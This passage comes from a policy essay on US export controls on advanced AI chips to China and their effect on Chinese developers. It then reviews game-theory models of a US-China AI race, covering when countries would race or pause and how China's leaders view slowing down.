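The October 2022 rules aimed to stop China from buying or making advanced chips. Later rules mostly closed gaps. The first version limited the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia could sell China a chip with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced this limit with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, Mondaq reports.

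In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory and brought more foreign-made equipment under American jurisdiction, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List at the same time. In January 2025 BIS set out new checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Trump administration continued in this direction in April 2025 by blocking the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

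Trump then loosened the controls, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that had been off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January. The bureau would now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

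Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026). Independent laboratories in the United States also had to test the chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still warned that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

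Mast published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that between December and May, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department replied that applicants had to meet significant security requirements (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*).

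Some H200s later left for Asia, but many got no further than Hong Kong. About 600,000 were waiting there in November because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Chinese officials didn't want the country to rely more on American technology. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. The 600,000 figure is somewhat uncertain, because Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero. Both statements can be true only if most of the chips arrived after August or Nvidia recorded the sales elsewhere. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

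The table gives rough estimates of how long different numbers of H200 chips would need to repeat two earlier training runs. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the estimates assume that training uses 40% of that, as a well-run job might. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

| Number of H200s | Where the number comes from | Time to repeat Kimi K2.5 | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
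|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Approximate threshold in the November rule | 7 months | 53 years |
| 10,000 | Deliveries to each of several Chinese companies | 17 days | 4 years |
| 75,000 | Approvals for Alibaba | 2 days | 6 months |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 7 hours | 24 days |

No single company would have owned all 600,000, and each would have needed some to run experiments and serve customers. But the approved sales would have let the largest Chinese companies attempt training runs that few of them have enough computing power for today. The immediate obstacle was Beijing's import policy, which Chinese officials can change at any time.

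### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as new data centres there served Chinese customers. In May 2026 BIS restated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy advanced chips (Tolomia, 2026), but that guidance covered sales and didn't settle the rules on rental.

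The Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on chip rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. The bureau's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule covers "super intelligence (SI) chips", the administration's term for ordinary AI chips.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers access by companies from about 20 other places, such as Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share a workload count as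 one. A Chinese company can apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several separate sites, which would be enough for many experiments but not for one large training run.

To limit evasion, the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

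The rules now also require a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US. Manufacturers such as TSMC need a licence to deliver these chips to Chinese designers who lack approval, and they can rely less on those designers' own statements about what a chip can do.

The first effects came within days. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia, and TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that the restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow their next models in the short term. He had little reason to exaggerate bad news about his own company, so his warning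 is fairly good evidence that rented chips mattered.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power exported nothing and so needed no licence. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over rentals, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority. Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned some of these rentals, although companies had relied on its earlier advice. A successful lawsuit could remove some of the limits on rentals.

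### The bills in Congress

Congress could strengthen the controls and make them harder for a president to relax. Members of both parties pressed for this in November. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and restrict remote access to advanced chips |
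| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and impose American controls on foreign companies if talks fail |

Eastland says the OVERWATCH ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing two days before Scott's decision, described a permanent ban. A ban set at the level of Blackwell chips would still let officials license the H200, which is a generation older. In January, Mast's committee approved the original bill by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That bill would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard.

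The defence bill had not passed by early December. The House approved its own version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures have a better chance in this bill than as separate bills.

### How computing power still reaches Chinese developers

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support firm conclusions, and the estimate predates both the H200 decision and the November rule. Reuters' sources said in November 2026 that small quantities were still arriving through intermediaries, but gave no number.

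More recent prices suggest that smugglers couldn't meet Chinese demand for chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for servers with the newer Blackwell chips. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as people wanted, competition between them would have kept prices closer to those abroad. American controls are only partly responsible for the H200's price, however, since Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had approved.

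Rental was probably a larger source of computing power for some developers, because they could use whole data centres of current chips without moving anything across a border. There is no public figure for the total. Moonshot's cancelled lease indicates the size of one deal, and the November rule should reduce the total if data centres comply. Chinese users could still get access to chips that are already abroad through a company that hides its owners.

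The stock in Hong Kong could be China's quickest source of chips. If Beijing approved imports, China could receive 600,000 H200s without any new sales by Nvidia. In July, Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000, for training only, so that companies would use Chinese chips to run their finished models. Companies also keep the chips they bought before each new rule.

Chinese companies can also buy weaker American chips legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are a poor substitute for an H200 in a large training run, but they can do other work, such as running models for customers, which frees better chips for training.

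China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year. Output has probably risen since, but Korea JoongAng Daily reported in November 2026 that China was still short of advanced manufacturing capacity. In six months, BIS approved more than four times as many H200s and similar chips as Huawei was expected to make in all of 2025. The November rule makes domestic factories more important because Chinese designers can no longer rely on TSMC and Samsung.

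Chip controls can't restrict better algorithms. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and Chinese developers benefit from this with whatever chips they have. Controls can delay them in reaching a given level of capability but can't stop them from getting there.

### Whether the controls slowed China

After a classified briefing from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, the chairmen of two House committees said that restrictions on chips and equipment had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Both chairmen favour tighter controls, and nobody outside the briefing can check the evidence. The behaviour of Chinese companies is more persuasive evidence that the controls have worked. They have paid triple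 prices, rented chips in four neighbouring countries and warned investors about new limits, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough computing power.

It is harder to say how much time the controls have cost them. If the controls cut a developer's compute by a factor of k, the earlier catch-up formula, with k in place of 10, gives a delay of

t = log k ÷ log r years,

where r is again the yearly fall in the compute that a capability needs.

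| Compute left after the controls | Delay if the requirement falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| A fifth | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |

Nobody has measured k, the factor by which the controls have cut Chinese developers' compute. American developers may have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, but they also have far more money, so the controls explain only part of the difference. If the controls have left Chinese developers with between a half and a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have, the middle rate implies a delay of four to eight months.

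The measured gap of four to nine months leads to a similar answer. If Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls, the controls account for all of that gap, and they could account for more only if China would otherwise be ahead. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, so the controls have not steadily widened it, although they may have kept it from narrowing. Their effect could grow now that developers need more chips for experiments and post-training, and it would grow further if AI systems took over the research.

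Critics think the controls have done more harm than good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in 2025, puts the losses to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and predicts that these losses will reduce the companies' research for a decade. It gives no calculation for this figure, but some of the losses are clearly real. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though ASML still makes about a fifth of its sales there. The essay also counts China's restrictions on rare earths among the harms, because Beijing imposed them in retaliation.

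The essay is right that DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 show that Chinese companies can build advanced AI despite the controls. But DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips. Jack Clark of Anthropic made this point in 2025, though his company competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for the controls.

On safety, the essay objects that controls make international cooperation on AI impossible. That was too pessimistic, since Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 while most of the controls were still in force. Its warning about Taiwan is harder to dismiss. If China can't buy TSMC's chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories and more reason to resent an American lead that depends on them.

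The most important criticism is that the controls speed up China's efforts to supply itself. The essay cites Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. A ban on foreign chips does give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, whose money pays for better products. But China wanted its own chips long before 2022, and its 2017 plan named high-end chips as a weakness.

The H200 sales partly tested whether American bans were the main reason for China's pursuit of self-sufficiency. If they were, an offer of good American chips should have weakened that pursuit. Instead, Beijing kept most of the chips out and told companies to favour Chinese processors. Beijing may have learned from three years of controls not to trust American supply, in which case selling more chips won't restore its trust. Either way, the case for selling H200s to keep China dependent on American technology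 looks weak.

Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking equipment make those chips harder to produce. China's shortage of advanced factories suggests that the equipment controls have so far slowed it more than the extra demand has helped. That could reverse if Chinese companies learned to make the most advanced machines, and the chip controls would then have helped fund a competitor to Nvidia.

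### Dependence on allies and enforcement

The equipment controls work only if the Netherlands and Japan take part, because their companies make machines that China can't yet replace. The Cairo Review says the October 2022 rules drew both countries into the dispute against their will, and that they still object to parts of the American approach. The MATCH Act would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies, after which the officials would have to impose controls even without an agreement. Washington can impose controls on ASML because the company's machines contain American technology, but each use of that power gives foreign companies another reason to stop using American parts. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Congress has since softened that provision to allow servicing with American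 permission.

The rental rule depends on a different group of countries, those that host the data centres. BIS can't search a data centre in Johor or Jakarta without local help, and the host country earns money from the centre's Chinese customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to report their chip imports and electricity use. Where governments are less helpful, the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. The US has the most leverage over countries that want advanced chips for themselves and have no other supplier, so it may be able to restrain a new project in the Gulf or Southeast Asia far more easily than one in China.

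American enforcement has been uneven too. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a delay of about a year, which is longer than the American lead.

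Location tracking could make enforcement faster. Nvidia and other companies had called it untested and possibly unworkable, but Nvidia announced around the start of December that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The software can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not who is using a chip that stayed there, so enforcing the rental rule will still depend on what data centres know about their customers and are willing to tell American officials.

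## How a rival responds when one country holds back

Export controls can slow Chinese developers whether or not China's government agrees. Beyond that, how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what Beijing does. If China presses ahead, the American lead shrinks by the full length of the slowdown, but if China slows down too, the lead may not shrink at all. Cruz and Johnson assume that China would press ahead. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a rival would have good reason to press ahead.

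### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak research by being careless. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

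The solution is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams and extra enmity therefore make everyone less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because winning then depends more on skill than on taking risks.

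Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster: two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
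| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to take risks. In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its margin over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.2 would accept an 80% chance of disaster. No sane government would accept that risk, and the model produces this result because it assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing.

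Extra teams and more information do not always make the race more dangerous. Extra teams make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest between two states in which luck matters. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

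e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and almost always if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that when each side's capability is made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The added danger outweighs the reduced competition only when small advantages are highly decisive, so in most races public knowledge makes a disaster less likely.

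Evaluators publish several estimates a year of the gap between American and Chinese models, so the US-China race is fairly similar to the version with public information. The estimates probably do little harm if a lead of a few months doesn't decide the race. But they could be dangerous if both governments believed it did, because a gap of four to nine months would look small enough to close by taking risks.

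However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Politicians usually describe a simpler choice, between racing and holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes this picture, summarizes the usual argument as saying that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Alex Capri, a technology and trade specialist at the National University of Singapore quoted by CBS News, thinks the United States and China do face a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they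 both stay silent than if they both betray.

The table shows a race with this structure. The numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is the value to the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. In this case, neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its own.

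Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has a different structure. They start from the assumptions of those who favor racing, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, they argue, the familiar dangers of racing are severe: a rival might attack before the project was finished, a system that improved fast enough to give such an advantage would be especially hard to control, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home.

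If these dangers are serious, even a country that races alone is worse off than if nobody raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The table uses their numbers, arranged to fit that definition.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

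Two outcomes are now stable: both hold back, or both race. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability q, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which means that q must exceed one ninth, or 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to exceed 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the worse a race would be, the less perfect the methods for checking compliance need to be.

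This argument is strong against people who believe in a decisive advantage and think racing is safe. It is weaker against someone who fears the rival more than the technology. In the paper's example, the United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, building it is the safer choice, because it carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries 20%. The decision depends on China's response, since holding back would be safer if American restraint cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

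Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out for RAND exactly where one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting risks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

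(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. Both countries will race if the added danger costs 1, but they can both hold back if it costs 3.

In this model, both countries see the danger the same way. If they disagreed, the less worried country could decide the outcome. It would speed up, both would face the added danger, and the more worried country would then do better by speeding up too.

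Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, each of which ends without AGI with probability p. In the meantime, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c)

is less than the extra income per round that a country earns by holding back alongside its rival instead of racing alone. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, that extra income must exceed 1 if AGI is as likely as not to arrive in each round, but only 0.11 if the chance is 10%. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI is far off. But holding back has to earn more than racing, and for companies that compete for customers the opposite is more likely.

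Countries that can change course can also sustain restraint if both hold back until one cheats and then both race permanently. If AGI is distant enough, this works as long as both are better off when both hold back than when both race, which is an easier condition to meet. But each country must be able to tell whether the other has cheated.

A later RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these dangers could also create conditions for cooperation.

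In Abraham and colleagues' model, holding back alone does not improve safety, because everyone bears the full cost c as soon as either country speeds up. This assumption largely determines whether one country should hold back by itself. The conclusion could change if the danger depended on which country finished first.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends on who wins. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The model has two countries (a leader and a follower) and five quantities.

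| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap, the leader's advantage in things like compute, research and wealth | 0 if they are level, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage, the share of the prize that the loser misses | 0 to 1 |
| C | Cost of an uncontrolled ASI, compared with the value of a safe win | Can exceed 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether ASI is possible and what it takes | Above 0 |
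| s | Safety level, the chance that a winner keeps control | 1 for a country that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control, whichever country that is. If s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × (s₁ − (1 − s₁) × C) + P(lose) × (s₂ × (1 − W) − (1 − s₂) × C).

When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

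1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with m = 1/σ. Safety takes effort away from speed, so a country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ.

A country pauses once it considers an uncontrolled ASI costly enough. Let R be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The country will join a rival's pause if

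C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (s × W ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

The two thresholds for each country divide the possible situations into four "worlds".

- **Safe Harmony.** Both countries pause because catastrophe would cost each of them more than racing could gain.
- **Preemption.** Both countries race, even if they know a race is likely to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. The plainer name used below is the mutual race.
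- **Trust.** Either both pause or both race, as in Katzke and Futerman's game.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses because it would probably win anyway and fears catastrophe. The follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI also makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. They accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited.

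### A leader that pauses alone

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), the gap and the uncertainty are both 0.2, and losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 1). The model then gives these thresholds for C.

| | Joins its rival's pause | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | At any cost | 0.70 |
| Follower | 1.57 | 3.63 |

When C is 1, the leader pauses and the follower races, whatever the other does. The expected payoffs, with the leader's listed first in each pair, show how close the leader's decision is.

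| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| **Leader races** | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

If both race, the leader wins 73% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 56%. The follower wins the other 44% of the time, and a catastrophe can happen only in those cases, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 44% of 15%, or 6.6%. On these numbers, the lower chance of catastrophe slightly outweighs the leader's greater chance of losing.

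Small changes to the case produce different results.

| Change | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pauses | Races |
| Catastrophe costs half as much (C = 0.5) | Races | Races |
| Catastrophe costs twice as much (C = 2) | Pauses | Pauses |
| Less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | Races | Races |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | Pauses | Pauses |
| No gap (Δ = 0) | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |

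A wider gap between the countries makes the follower less willing to pause, but also makes its refusal less important. When the countries are level and C is 1, they can agree to pause if they trust each other. In the original case, the follower refuses because an honest contest would leave it with only a 27% chance of winning. If the gap were 0.6, pausing alone would cut the leader's chance of winning only from 95% to 90% and leave a 1.4% chance of catastrophe. This supports Amodei's idea that a country with a large lead has room to slow down, but it also suggests that tighter export controls would make China less willing to join a pause.

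### What the model leaves out

The most important limit is that "pausing" in the worked case must mean developing superintelligence more carefully, since a country that has paused still wins more than half the time. If the law stopped the leader's development altogether and the follower raced, the follower would win and the chance of catastrophe would return to 15%, the same as if both had raced. The leader would have given up its 73% chance of winning without reducing the risk, so racing would be better at any value of C. The case for pausing alone therefore supports strict safety rules or a slower pace, but not an indefinite unilateral moratorium.

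A real halt might do somewhat better than this, because the follower would have less new American work to copy and could be more careful without a competitor. The follower also would not necessarily win if the halt were shorter than the lead.

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are guesses, and the true risk could be far higher or lower. The same 15% figure determines how much speed a country gains by racing, but in reality some ways of cutting corners might be dangerous without saving much time, and some safety work might take almost no time.

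The modeled contest has one round and two players. Real governments can start carefully, watch each other and change their minds, which may help or harm a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more countries. They also note that the model leaves out a third choice, in which a country keeps developing AI but spends more on safety, and that governments aren't single minds. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about the country's interests over decades.

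Governments also act on their beliefs about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. In the worked case, the leader would join a pause however small it thought C was, so a joint pause depends on how much the follower, currently China, fears an uncontrolled ASI.

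### What China says it wants

China's published targets mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, launched the AI Plus initiative. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers already use AI, that over 600 million people use generative AI, and that the core AI industry is worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The government's 2017 plan set that value as a goal for 2030, so China may have met it about four years early, though state media have an incentive to report success and may have counted differently.

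People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) makes the same argument. The Communist Party newspaper's November article on AI as an "engine" of development opens with robotic arms in factories and driverless trucks in mines. Xi Jinping has called AI an epochal technological transformation, alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, and wants China to depend less on foreign technology. But he has warned provincial leaders against treating AI as a race to spend and subsidise, according to Telepolis.pl's *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*.

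None of these targets requires superintelligence. They support the view that the two countries are running different races, but public plans don't rule out a secret project or a change of policy. A country that puts AI into 90% of its economy will also have built much of the infrastructure and trained many of the engineers that a more ambitious project would need.

Some Chinese companies have gone further than the government. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited him to argue that a unilateral moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". Alibaba also sells the cloud computing that customers need for AI, so talk of superintelligence is good for its business. The announcement is fair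 evidence that a major Chinese company would continue if the Americans stopped, but it doesn't show that Beijing has chosen to race for dominance.

Chen Deli, who represented DeepSeek at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, expected AI to eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and profoundly disrupt society. He wanted AI companies to warn people which jobs would go first. Vedomosti treats mass unemployment as a threat to the bargain between the Chinese Communist Party and the public. If Chinese leaders share that worry, they have a reason to control the pace of AI that is unrelated to the United States.

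### China's own AI rules

China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some ways. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content. No American law for frontier models requires approval before release.

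These rules would do little to stop a dangerous project, because they cover services for the public and exempt research and internal use. A developer could train a very powerful model and run it privately without breaking them. Still, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with the rules, which is some evidence against the claim that regulation makes a country lose the race.

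They also fit a political explanation of Chinese policy. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control. A government with that priority should fear a system that nobody can direct (a high C in the model), but it might also fear that an American superintelligence would end Party rule (a high W). The first fear is a reason to pause and the second is a reason to race, so the Party's concern with control doesn't settle which China would choose.

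### Whether China would race if America slowed down

Chinese leaders talk openly about losing control of AI. CBS News reports that Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. In *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展*, an article in the state newspaper Guangming Daily, Ai and Zhu (2026) write mainly about poorer countries' access to AI but also urge countries to guard against this risk. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day".

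Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. After Amodei asked for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that Chinese officials see the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

That rejection shows that China won't help to preserve an American lead, but not how it would respond to equal limits on both countries, or to American developers who slowed down without asking for anything. Amodei had asked for democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they slowed down, which meant China would stay behind permanently. A follower could refuse those terms in any of the four worlds except Safe Harmony. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026)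 gives a similar reason for distrust when it objects to any country pursuing its own security at others' expense.

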